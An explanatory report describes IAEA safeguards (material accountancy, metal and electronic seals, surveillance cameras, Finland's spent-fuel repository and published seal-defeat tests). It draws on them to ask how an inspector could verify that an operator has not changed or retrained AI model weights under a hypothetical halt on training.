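# IAEA seals and continuity of knowledge as a model for checking that AI weights stay unchanged

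## Nuclear safeguards and the question of unchanged weights

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states use nuclear material only for the purposes they have agreed to. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, audit the records of reactors and fuel plants, seal containers and leave cameras running in storage halls. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the agency's work at roughly 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or two or three per facility. Because inspectors cannot be everywhere, much of the system serves to show whether anything has changed since their last visit.

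The same problem could arise for artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose governments agreed to stop training new frontier models (the most capable ones) but let companies keep running the models they already had. The inspecting party (the verifier), whether an international agency or a rival state, would want to know that the operator had not changed those models. The operator is the party that owns and runs the facility, together with its government where the two act as one. An AI model consists of stored numbers called weights, which are much easier to copy, swap and put back than fuel rods.

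### What safeguards have to detect

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The standard text for the resulting agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The agency's Board of Governors asked its Director General to use that text as the basis for negotiating with each state.

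Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) distinguish two objectives in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. The safeguards objective, in paragraph 2, is to verify that no state diverts material to nuclear weapons. The technical objective, in paragraph 28, is the one inspectors can plan around. It is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection.

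The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount from which a state might make one explosive device. Whether detection is timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. That would take seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. Diversion covers removal from peaceful use for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds material missing need not prove what the state wanted it for.

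In a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA tries to detect three things: diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country. Each has a rough counterpart in AI. An operator could replace or alter its declared weights, train a new model on declared hardware, or build a secret data centre. Seals and cameras help mainly with monitoring declared items at declared sites, and seals cannot reveal hidden sites.

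### Accountancy, and the time between visits

Under paragraph 29 of the IAEA's standard text, material accountancy is the measure "of fundamental importance", with containment and surveillance as "important complementary measures". Accountancy means measuring nuclear material and comparing the result with the declared inventory. The state divides its facilities into material balance areas and reports, for each one, what was there at the start, what came in, what went out and what a physical count found at the end. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

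MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory as measured

A store that opened with 100 kg, received 20 kg and shipped 30 kg should hold 90 kg. If the closing measurement is 89.8 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.2 kg. Because every measurement has some error, paragraph 30 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy with the figure. Inspectors then have to judge whether the 0.2 kg is measurement error or theft.

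Accountancy describes the material only at the moment of measurement. In the months between measurements, the agency relies on containment and surveillance, which uses physical barriers, seals, cameras and sensors to detect movement of the material or access to it. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a United States weapons laboratory, illustrates the problem with a classroom exercise. The class picks an object and puts it in a box, and the instructor takes the box home for the night. The students have to list methods that would let them detect, the next morning, any attempt to remove, replace or alter the object. The instructor plays the operator, the party under suspicion, who has tools and a whole night alone with the box.

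The IAEA defines the terms as follows.

- **Containment** is the structure of a facility, container or piece of equipment, in so far as it prevents undetected access to the items inside or undetected movement of them. The weight falls on "undetected". A wall need not keep the operator out, provided that nobody can get through it without leaving a mark.
- **Surveillance** is the collection of information by inspectors' own observation or by recording devices. It covers the nuclear material and also the containment, the agency's own equipment and activity on the site.
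- A **seal** is a "tamper indicating device" that joins the movable parts of a containment, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the containment. Each seal has a unique identity, which stops an operator from cutting one off and fitting a duplicate. It reveals entry and does not prevent it.

The IAEA adds that a seal works only as part of a sealing system, which also includes the enclosure and the way the inspector attached the seal. Inspectors must examine all three, because someone could saw through the floor of a crate and leave the seal on its lid intact.

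All of this serves "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken body of evidence that nobody has moved, replaced or altered what inspectors verified earlier. The agency uses the phrase throughout its glossary's chapter on containment and surveillance but gives it no entry of its own. It probably makes more sense as a level of confidence than as something a verifier either has or lacks. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014), by researchers at Purdue University and at the Sandia and Oak Ridge laboratories, treats that confidence as a function of factors including the time since the last measurement, the surveillance in place, the authentication of the data and what the agency knows about how its systems have failed before.

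A broken seal does not by itself show that material has gone, since operators sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA resolves such an anomaly by measuring the material again, which usually works because any plutonium that was removed will be missing from the store. But the agency's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Nuclear inspectors therefore already face a physical version of restoration, which for digital data means putting back an earlier state so that a later check detects no change. Restoring data requires only a backup, whereas the physical version requires a second stock of plutonium or a convincing fake.

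### The right to attach a seal

Inspectors hold these powers by agreement with the state, under fairly tight conditions. Paragraph 74(d) of INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to use surveillance and containment measures. Under paragraph 75(d), it may arrange to use its own surveillance equipment but may install it only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements", the detailed technical annex it negotiates with each state. Paragraph 75(e) attaches the same condition to seals. A state therefore does not agree to a camera in any particular hall just by signing the main agreement.

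The standard text also caps inspection effort. For facilities above a small threshold, paragraph 79 limits routine inspection to what is "necessary and sufficient to maintain continuity of knowledge" of the flow and inventory of material, so the phrase serves as a limit on intrusion. Paragraph 80 allows one sixth of a man-year of routine inspection per year for a reactor or a sealed store. For other plants handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum is at least one and a half man-years, nine times as much. These figures give some idea of how much inspection both sides can avoid when a store is closed and sealed.

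Two further provisions would matter to anyone drafting an AI equivalent. The state must report without delay if a containment has unexpectedly changed so much that unauthorised removal of nuclear material has become possible. The agency must also protect commercial and industrial secrets, which would be far harder in AI because the weights being inspected are themselves the secret, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model.

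### Weights, accelerators, hashes and attestation

A modern AI model is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers by which the computer multiplies. Training sets the weights. The computer runs the model on example data, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should improve the output, and repeats this a very large number of times. Developers can also resume training on a finished model to change its behaviour or add to its abilities. During ordinary use, called inference, the computer applies the weights to a user's input and returns an answer. The conversation is held in separate working memory, and the weights do not change.

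Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that perform these multiplications in bulk and hold weights in their attached memory. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so operators commonly split one copy across several accelerators, and a busy service runs many copies at once. A claim that the weights have not changed therefore applies to every copy on all of these machines.

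Two tools from computer security, hashes and attestation, are similar to an inspector's checks. A hash is a short value computed from data of any length. Changing one weight out of a trillion yields a different hash, and finding different data with the same hash is computationally infeasible. A verifier could record the hash of the declared weights as a baseline for later comparison without seeing the weights, which partly addresses the secrecy problem. Attestation is a device's signed report on its own state, made in response to a challenge containing a nonce, an unpredictable number that stops the operator from replaying an old answer. Both tools help only if the device computes and reports correctly, and the operator, who owns the device, might tamper with it.

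### Why a halt on training would raise the question

States would need to verify that AI weights stay unchanged if an agreement let inference continue rather than closing every AI data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of verification mechanisms, an informal digest of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, notes that most chips that run AI can also train it, so states would need some way to check an operator's claim to be doing only inference. Without such a check, an operator could keep improving a permitted model in small steps and serve each new version under the old name.

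Evidence of unchanged weights would close off that route. An operator could still train a model in secret, but could not run it on the declared hardware without changing the weights stored there, which would remove much of the reason to cheat. The methods that MIRI lists for detecting large-scale training check activity instead, through chip logs, repeat runs of a sample of the work on trusted machines, and patterns of power draw and network traffic. MIRI discusses matching weights in connection with evaluations, where a verifier might require proof that the model being tested is the one in deployment, to catch an operator who submits a weaker one. MIRI would obtain that proof from trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that can attest to what they are running, but it doubts that those in existing chips would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

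No agreement in force appears to require evidence that AI weights have stayed unchanged. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, writes that no international regulatory body for AI exists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues discuss a hypothetical AI treaty without assessing its political prospects.

### Existing comparisons with the IAEA

Krawec's paper is the most direct attempt so far to carry IAEA practice over tool by tool. She lists 24 verification tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, looks for a counterpart to each in model development and in computing hardware, and assesses feasibility on four counts: technical difficulty, the institutions required, political will and time. In her main text she discusses three of them:

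| IAEA tool | Counterpart proposed for AI | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source information database | A public, tagged collection of model releases, papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting scheme | Developers publish more than they have to, such as incident reports and red-teaming results | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all hardware in a data centre, submitted to a central authority | Low |

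The ratings depend more on consent than on technology. Anyone can build the database, but the inventory requires a body with the power to demand it, and no such body exists. The inventory is still the most important tool for checking weights, because a verifier has to know which accelerators exist before checking what they hold. But it covers only hardware, so even a complete and accurate list of chips would not show which weights are in their memory.

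Krawec compares tools, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, compare inspectorates. In a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, they find that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, whereas multilateral ones use institutional inspectors in 47% of cases. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of rival states inspecting each other. They take this as support for monitoring AI hardware continuously, with on-site inspection as a backstop. That seems a little hasty, because the figure is a correlation and a few organisations with permanent networks of cameras and sensors could account for most of it. The difference between the two kinds of verifier still matters, because an agreement between two rival states would have no neutral agency to make the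 seals.

Krawec reports that the many opponents of an "IAEA for AI" tend to object to the organisation as a model, citing differences in the technology, in enforceability and in the role of states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who favour a new inspectorate, concede three weak points in the analogy: the same AI accelerators can be used for medicine and cyberweapons, AI companies can pay many times an inspector's salary, and AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. These are serious objections to copying the institution, but they leave open whether a verifier could carry out the narrower task of checking that a model's weights have not changed.

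### Four claims about weights

"The weights have not changed" can mean several things, and people can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for another. Let D be the weights the operator declared, and W(t) the weights on the declared hardware at time t. The baseline is at t₀ and a later check is at t₁.

| Claim | Exact statement | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are the declared ones | W(t₀) = D | A measurement agrees with the declared inventory |
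| They are the same now as before | W(t₁) = W(t₀) | A second measurement agrees with the first |
| They were the same throughout | W(t) = W(t₀) for every t from t₀ to t₁ | An intact sealing system and a camera record without gaps |
| No training took place | No computation on the declared hardware trained a model between t₀ and t₁ | No undeclared production at a declared facility |

The operator chooses which weights to declare, and a matching hash shows only that the file checked is the declared one. It does not show that the file holds the company's best model, or that customers' questions go to that model rather than one on another rack.

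A check that finds the original weights in place does not prove that they were there the whole time. An operator who loads different weights on Monday, uses them all week and restores the originals on Friday will pass a comparison on Saturday. In a plutonium store, a matching measurement is stronger evidence that nothing changed between checks, because an operator who removed material would have to bring it back or find a substitute good enough to pass the measurement.

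The fourth claim, that nobody trained, is independent of the other three. An operator can copy the declared weights into spare memory and train the copy, and every hash of the original will still match. The operator can also change the weights without any training, either by loading a model trained elsewhere or for innocent reasons, such as storing the same model at lower numerical precision to save memory. Proof that the weights stayed the same is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for proof that nobody trained. A halt on training concerns the fourth claim, and unchanged weights would be partial evidence for it, which would be stronger the more memory and computing power the verifier could account for. Seals bear on the third claim, since they are designed to cover the whole interval between two visits.

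## The IAEA's metal seal and its replacement

For most of its history, the IAEA has usually relied on a copper and brass seal no larger than a coin to show whether something was opened between visits. Inspectors have used this metal cap seal since the 1960s on containers, hatches and casks, and on the agency's own cameras and equipment cabinets. The seal is passive, meaning it has no battery or electronics. It can't log the time of each opening as an electronic seal can, and at most bears a physical mark. The agency learns nothing until an inspector comes back to look, sometimes years later.

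### How inspectors use the cap seal

Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, an article from the *IAEA Bulletin* of October 2022, follows the seal from one inspection to the next. The steps are:

1. Inspectors record the seal's number and unique marking before they apply it, as the IAEA explains in a call for new seal designs.
2. At the facility, the inspector runs a multistranded wire around the item and threads it through the base of the seal.
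3. The inspector snaps a double copper cap onto the base, which closes the loop. The seal works only once, so nobody can open it and then use it again in the ordinary way.
4. The seal stays in place until an inspector returns.
5. The returning inspector examines the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire, and takes away the cap, base and wire. If the item is to stay closed, the inspector fits a new seal.
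6. At the agency's headquarters in Vienna, staff compare the inside of the seal with the record.

The marks they look for are random scratches and smears of solder on the inner surface of the cap. According to the IAEA's technical handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), staff compare images of the marks from installation and removal by eye. With about 20,000 cap seals to check each year, the agency found this "very labour intensive". It kept the seal for so long because it is simple and cheap, and because inspectors can attach or remove it quickly, which limits their exposure in places with radiation.

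Seals go to Vienna for checking because their marks are inside a closed cap, and a seal cannot be reused once it has been opened to read them. An inspector on site can judge the condition of the wire and the container but cannot establish that the seal is the original. If the operator had fitted a good counterfeit, the agency would find out only after the inspector had gone home. For plutonium metal, the warning time is only days, so even a short delay in reading a seal uses up a fair part of it. The sealed item also needs a new seal after every check, and the agency has to monitor returned seals for radiation.

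### Identity and integrity

Staff who examine a returned seal must check that it is the one the inspector attached (its identity) and that nobody has opened it (its integrity). They need both checks because someone could open and reclose the original seal or replace it with a new one of the same design.

The difference is easiest to see in the bolts that the agency uses to seal containers of spent fuel under water. Each one replaces a standard bolt in the lid. It contains a random arrangement of metal discs that identifies it, and a part that breaks when someone tries to remove the bolt. An inspector sends ultrasonic pulses into the bolt and compares the echoes with those recorded at installation. According to the IAEA, the inspector can detect that the breakable part has broken and still confirm from the discs that the bolt is the original.

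These findings lead to different inquiries because an original seal may simply have broken by accident, while an intact seal with the wrong marks is much harder to explain innocently. A record-keeping error could still account for the wrong marks.

Digital weights have neither a unique identity nor a built-in sign of tampering. A cap seal can be identified by its scratches, which are hard to reproduce, but two copies of a file are identical. A verifier can therefore check whether the contents match, but not whether this is the same copy as before. A file that has been altered and then restored also shows no sign of the change, whereas a cut wire shows that a seal has been opened.

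### The wire and the container walls

The cap only closes the wire loop, so its marks will still match when checked in Vienna if someone got in through the wire or the container wall. In 2011 the agency was developing an eddy current probe to check the wire and expected to start using it in the field the following year. Such a probe induces small currents in metal and detects the disturbance that a break or repair causes. It would supplement the inspector's visual check of the wire, which runs around the outside of the container, where the operator can reach it between inspections.

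Walls are harder to check because they have more surface. Under the agency's handbook, a thorough check must cover the whole surface of the container, including welded joints, since someone could cut a hole and weld it shut. A laser scanner can help by mapping the cracks, pits, corrosion and dents on part of the surface in three dimensions, so that inspectors can compare the map with an earlier one. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that inspectors used this system on casks of spent fuel in Canada in 2024. A related laser system identifies individual cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by irregularities in the surface of the metal. This makes it harder to substitute another cylinder.

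Unlike the contents of a steel cask, the weights on a computer can be replaced over a network cable while every seal on the cabinet stays intact. A verifier who wanted to seal a machine would therefore have to treat its data connections as part of the containment.

### The field verifiable passive seal

In 2011 the agency still planned to modernise the metal seal by reading each one's surface with a laser. This was expected to produce fewer errors than comparison by eye and eventually to allow checks on site. The agency also asked outside designers whether new materials or methods could let an inspector confirm a seal's authenticity without breaking it. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that verification in the field would give inspectors more timely results. They work for the IAEA, which ran the project that produced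 the replacement.

The field verifiable passive seal (FVPS) consists of aluminium and polycarbonate. Inspectors need no tools to apply it, and it requires no power or maintenance. Its parts have unique structures, with patterns etched into their surfaces, so that a copy should be detectable. The important change is in how inspectors check it:

- On attaching the seal, the inspector enters its location in dedicated software and takes three reference photographs through a special lens and light. The software relays the pictures and the facility details to headquarters.
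- On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with the same kind of reader and compares the new pictures with the reference photographs.

The result is available on the spot. According to an IAEA account of a demonstration at its General Conference, the software also records who attached and checked each seal, where and when, which the agency previously tracked by hand. A seal that passes can presumably stay in place, so the inspector would not have to end one sealed period and start another.

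The agency made the old comparison in a building it controls, away from the operator. The new one depends on a portable reader, its software and its reference images, and an operator who altered any of them might get a counterfeit accepted. The copies in Vienna help only if somebody compares later photographs with them. The change still seems to favour the agency, because the reader travels with the inspector, whereas the seal spends months in the operator's building.

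Inspectors could already check some passive seals in the field. One was the COBRA seal, which has a loop of many plastic fibres instead of a metal wire. The seal body holds the ends of the fibres in a random pattern, and an inspector shines light into the loop and photographs the magnified ends. The COBRA V version adds reflective metal particles, fixed at random in the polycarbonate body during moulding, which appear in the same photograph. This photograph can help the inspector check the seal's identity, and it should also show serious damage to the loop because the light has to pass through the fibres.

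| Passive seal | What identifies it | Where staff confirm its identity |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap seal | Scratches and solder smears inside the cap | Headquarters, after removal |
| FVPS | Etched patterns and unique structure | On site, against three photographs |
| COBRA V | Pattern of fibre ends and reflective particles | On site, against a reference image |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Random arrangement of metal discs | On site, under water |

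The changeover has been slow. By 2022 the agency had made the FVPS for pilot use and planned to expand deployment from 2023. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" the old one, so both were still in service.

The scale of the job probably explains some of the delay. In 2023, the latest year for which an official count was found, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and carried out 3,136 in-field verifications, or about eight seals for each verification. The IAEA reported 25,900 seals for 2019, and the total for 2021 was 27,900. These figures cover every type of seal. Wagman puts the number of passive seals in 2021 at over 17,000, about three-fifths of that year's total. The agency had a similar workload in 2009, when it detached and verified 19,662 seals and checked another 8,532 in place.

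These are all counts of seals checked, not of seals in use at one time, and they can't show how many openings the inspectors missed. Evidence on that has to come from tests in which people try to defeat seals without being noticed.

### The Los Alamos and Argonne tests

Roger Johnston led the best-known programme of such tests, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and later at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. His Vulnerability Assessment Team used a strict definition of success. Los Alamos's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected, so simply cutting a seal off does not count.

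Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* reports a study of 94 passive and electronic seals from commercial makers and the United States government. Most were in widespread use, and the team learned how to defeat all of them. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports a more thorough assessment of what its abstract describes as 198 additional seals, with new results for the earlier ones. A later summary, Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, puts the number studied in detail at 244. That is fewer than the two papers' combined 292, so the samples must overlap or the team must have changed how it counted.

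Over half of the 244 seals were in use for critical applications, and about 19% (46 designs) played a role in nuclear safeguards. In Argonne's tests, a single attacker, well practised in the particular attack, used only low-tech methods. In a press release on the team's work, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported defeat times from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes.

More expensive seals were only slightly harder to defeat. The unit prices of the seals in Argonne's summary differed by a factor of 10,000, but the Los Alamos team found that each extra dollar added, on average, less than one second to the time needed to defeat a seal. The researchers had expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat.

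These results count against treating a seal as proof. An operator has the whole interval between inspections to defeat one, which is far longer than four minutes. A government could also bring more people and much better equipment than Johnston's lone attacker had.

But the results do not give a failure rate for the IAEA. The four-minute average covers many kinds of seal and is not specific to the agency's cap seal. The timings come from an attacker who had already practised, so they probably leave out much of the preparation. "Nuclear safeguards" can also mean a country's protection of its own material against theft, and Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) themselves stress in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* how far domestic safeguards differ from international ones. Argonne's summary was online by 2008, more than a decade before the FVPS, so it contains no evidence about the new seal.

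### What better practice can do

Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, holds that every seal can be defeated and that makers and users greatly overestimate how hard their own seals are to defeat, but he does not conclude that inspectors should give up seals. He also denies that there is a "best" seal, since the right choice depends on the adversary, the consequences of failure, the containers and doors, and the people who will check the seals, including their training.

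The Los Alamos team counted a seal as defeated if the tampering went unnoticed, so a seal's strength depends partly on the people inspecting it. The same seal can be weak under a hurried glance and much stronger under a careful comparison with a record. The team described defeating seals as "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware". Much of the remedy therefore lies in the inspection protocol, which covers what inspectors record at the start, what they compare it with, and how long they leave a seal in place. The IAEA already limits its adhesive seals to temporary uses of 24 hours or less.

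Training addresses the same weakness, because inspectors need to know what tampering looks like on each type of seal. The FVPS reader should make the agency less dependent on inspectors noticing scratches, but they still have to examine the wire and the container. Johnston and colleagues also recommend adversarial vulnerability assessments, in which testers look for weaknesses as an attacker would, so that the owner can fix them. The IAEA has an independent body assess every sealing system it authorises. Such assessment seems essential for a design that stays in service for decades, because a government that finds a weakness can exploit it for as long as inspectors use the seal.

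The IAEA's other defence is to avoid relying on the seal alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a seal check catches half of all improper openings and a camera review catches 60%. If the two fail independently, the share that escapes both is

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

so the combination catches 80%. Quantity can help as well. If a store kept plutonium in one-kilogram containers, an operator would need to open eight of them to obtain a significant quantity. Even if inspectors had only a 20% chance of noticing each opening, the chance that all eight would escape notice is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

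The weak point in both calculations is the assumption that failures are independent. A method that defeats one seal will probably defeat the next seven, which would bring the chance of escape back towards 80%. An insider who can interfere with both the camera and the seal would undo much of the benefit of having both. Between July 2024 and June 2025 the agency approved a dual containment and surveillance system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. How much the second measure adds there will depend on how independent it is of the first.

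## Electronic seals and cameras on spent nuclear fuel

The IAEA depends most heavily on seals and cameras at dry stores of spent fuel, like the one in Brazil. Spent fuel first sits for years in a pool of water, where inspectors can see and measure it. The operator may then load it into thick-walled casks and leave them closed for decades. Bernd Richter's *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives*, a survey from about 2008, explains that governments settled the legal role of seals and cameras when most safeguarded material was still accessible. Operators now store casks that they don't intend to open for periodic counts.

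Where inspectors can sample and measure items, the IAEA plans its sampling to achieve a chosen probability of detection, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. Richter notes that nobody can calculate such a figure for a facility where inspectors take only qualitative measurements, or none. When an inspection of a cask store finds no problems, the agency is therefore relying on its judgement of the quality of a record and cannot give a probability of detection.

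### What inspectors measure before closure

The last good opportunity to measure spent fuel is in the pool. Irradiated fuel makes the water around it glow blue, an effect called Cerenkov radiation, and an inspector with a viewing device above the pool can tell fuel from a dummy by the glow. If an operator removed only a few of the thin fuel pins from an assembly, the rest would still glow. To check for missing pins, the IAEA has a gamma-ray imaging system in a watertight ring, which can detect the removal of a single pin.

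Inspectors then have to ensure that result still holds once the fuel is in the closed store. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes how they do this when fuel moves from a pool to a storage silo. A neutron detector mounted on the transport cask shows whether anyone alters the contents on the way, and can run on battery power for up to eight weeks. At the silo, gamma detectors monitor the loading while cameras record the transfer.

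Once the container is closed, measuring the fuel again becomes steadily harder.

| Where the fuel is | What the verifier can rely on | What a new measurement would take |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Direct measurement and cameras | Instruments in or above the water |
| Transport cask | Neutron detector on the cask, cameras | Returning the fuel to a pool or a shielded cell |
| Closed dry cask | Seals, cameras, radiation readings from outside | Opening the cask |
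| Welded canister | The record of what went in, and the weld itself | Cutting the canister open |
| Backfilled tunnel | Records, and monitoring of the ways in | Digging the canister out |

### Finland's deep repository

The last two rows describe the plan for Olkiluoto in Finland, where the waste company Posiva has built an underground repository called Onkalo. The Finnish government granted the repository's operating licence on 22 October 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026), a Spanish news report. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) describes it as the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository. Posiva cannot start operations until Finland's nuclear safety regulator, STUK, carries out an inspection, and the company has given no detailed schedule for the start-up.

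Fuel will reach the encapsulation plant after 20 to 50 years in pools. Posiva will dry it, load it into a canister with a cast-iron core and a copper shell 5 cm thick, and friction-weld the copper lid on. A canister for the two older Olkiluoto reactors weighs 24.5 tonnes. A lift will take it down to about 430 metres, where bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will fill the space between the copper and the rock. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* lists the remaining barriers as more bentonite in the tunnel, a plug to close it, and finally the closure of the other underground openings. Posiva designed these barriers to keep radioactivity away from people, but they will also keep inspectors from reaching the fuel.

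Each canister holds enough material for its loss to matter. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, or roughly two tonnes in each. Fournier gives the yearly capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant as 800 tonnes of uranium or 8 tonnes of plutonium. At that 1% ratio, each Finnish canister would hold about 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities. This is a rough estimate, because the plutonium share varies with the fuel.

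A verifier would want to settle any doubts before the operator welds a spent fuel canister, which the IAEA gives as an example of an irreversible step. For this kind of plant, the IAEA describes a "near real time system" that compares the operator's declarations with records from safeguards equipment. The system can notify the operator that the required data have arrived, that the declarations agree with earlier ones, and that they match the equipment's records. The operator may then take the next step. If the check finds a discrepancy before welding, inspectors can measure the fuel again, but after burial somebody might have to excavate it.

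After burial, inspectors can no longer seal or photograph the canister, and the surrounding rock serves as containment, as the cask wall did before. The agency keeps the right to check that the facility matches its declared design until it has verified that the facility is decommissioned for safeguards purposes. It could also place radiation monitors at the openings through which a canister would have to leave. But someone could in principle dig a new opening, so a verifier would also need a way to detect undeclared excavation.

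Disposal is expected to continue until the 2120s, far longer than any camera will last. Richter warns that electronic components quickly become obsolete, so the record will have to survive many changes of equipment. World Nuclear News reports that Posiva must preserve essential data for the Finnish state, which takes over responsibility for the fuel after closure. But those are the operator's records, and a verifier would need to keep its own.

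### How the electronic seal works

Unlike a metal seal, the electronic optical sealing system, which Fournier describes, records when someone opened a cask. It works as follows:

1. The inspector runs a fibre-optic cable through the fastenings of the container and connects both ends to an electronic unit, which forms a closed loop.
2. The unit sends a pulse of light through the fibre at short intervals. If the light arrives at the other end, the loop is still closed.
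3. When someone opens the loop, the light stops arriving. The unit records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open.
4. The unit stores these entries in an encrypted internal memory and continues monitoring after someone closes the loop again.
5. An inspector reads the log, either on site or remotely, and compares it with the openings that the operator has declared.

The seal logs each opening and still works afterwards, so the agency can let an operator use it without an inspector present. In Richter's example, operators seal spent fuel casks themselves in front of a camera linked to the seal. Inspectors later compare the operator's declaration with the log and the pictures. They would treat an opening on a declared working day as routine but would need an explanation for one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

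The loop, like the wire of a metal seal, cannot reveal a hole in the cask wall. The underside of a heavy cask is particularly hard to examine, so the IAEA can fix a seal between the cask and an immovable object. If that seal is intact, the cask has not moved, and the IAEA does not need to lift it to check the underside.

When the operator welds a container shut, the weld can serve as a seal. Inspectors map its surface with a laser when the container enters service and again on later visits, much as they do with cask walls. If someone had cut the weld and made a new one, the maps should differ. This method needs no battery and leaves no device on the container for an operator to attack. However, it cannot show when a container was opened, and it cannot be used after burial because inspectors must be able to reach the weld.

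### From the lens to the inspector

Cameras cover the space around the casks. According to Richter, the agency had about 60 optical surveillance systems in early 1976, many built from home-movie cameras, and some inspectors developed the film in their hotel bathtubs. The IAEA had 1,133 video cameras deployed in 2009, and Fournier put the number at over 1,400 in 2016, the latest total found. These counts combine cameras that transmit their pictures with cameras whose pictures inspectors collect, so they do not show how many facilities are monitored remotely.

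The current model in Fournier's account, the next generation surveillance system (NGSS), takes still pictures at intervals of between one second and ten minutes or more. Still pictures use less battery power than film and are easier to review. The right interval depends on how long a suspicious event would remain visible. If an event lasts for a time d and the camera takes a picture every T minutes, the chance of at least one picture is

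P = d / T when d is shorter than T, and 1 otherwise,

provided that the operator cannot predict when the next picture is due. Suppose that moving a cask by crane takes an hour. A camera with a ten-minute interval would take about six pictures of it. Someone who crossed the hall in 30 seconds would have only a 5% chance of appearing, but could not carry a cask. Gabor Hadfi, who led the agency's surveillance team, made the same point about cranes to Fournier. Changing a model's weights needs no crane, and a camera in the hall might see nothing at all.

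The camera then has to protect the picture from the people who run the building. Its core component holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys, and has active sensors against tampering. Fournier reports three layers of cryptographic protection, which serve two separate purposes:

- **Authentication** lets the agency confirm that a picture came from that camera and that nobody has altered it. In a typical digital signature scheme, the device computes a hash of the picture and its time, then uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one. If someone changes a single pixel or the time, the check fails.
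- **Encryption** hides the picture from everyone except authorised staff. This mainly protects the state and the operator, whose premises are in the picture.

Inspectors can detect missing pictures by checking the camera's record against its timetable, since a valid signature on one picture does not show whether another is missing. A camera that takes one picture every ten minutes should produce 12,960 in 90 days. If an operator deleted an hour of pictures, six would be missing, and the operator could not replace them with old ones if each signature also covered the time the picture was taken.

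Few inspectors could look carefully at 12,960 pictures of a quiet hall, so software picks out the ones in which something moves. Inspectors then compare these with the activities the operator has reported. Richter says recording only changes in the scene can cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20, which could leave about 650 here. Inspectors are unlikely to see any movement the software misses.

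### Trusting a device in the operator's building

The operator controls the rooms, the lighting, the mains electricity and usually the network, so the agency makes the part it has to trust as small as possible. In Richter's account, the device authenticates its data right beside the sensor, ideally inside the same tamper-indicating enclosure, which only agency staff may service. The cables, computers and communication links beyond that point can be ordinary commercial equipment. Contractors can repair it, since any data they altered would fail the check in Vienna.

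Radiation detectors are harder to protect in this way because they usually have to be separate from the electronics that record their readings. An operator who could reach the cable between them might feed in a false signal, which the electronics would sign as genuine. The agency therefore has to protect the detector, the cable and the electronics separately.

A camera has a similar weakness because its signature authenticates only what reached the sensor. If someone placed a photograph of an undisturbed hall in front of the lens, the camera would record the photograph and the signature would still be valid. Cryptography cannot solve this problem, so whoever plans the surveillance has to address it by choosing where to mount the camera and what else should monitor the same space.

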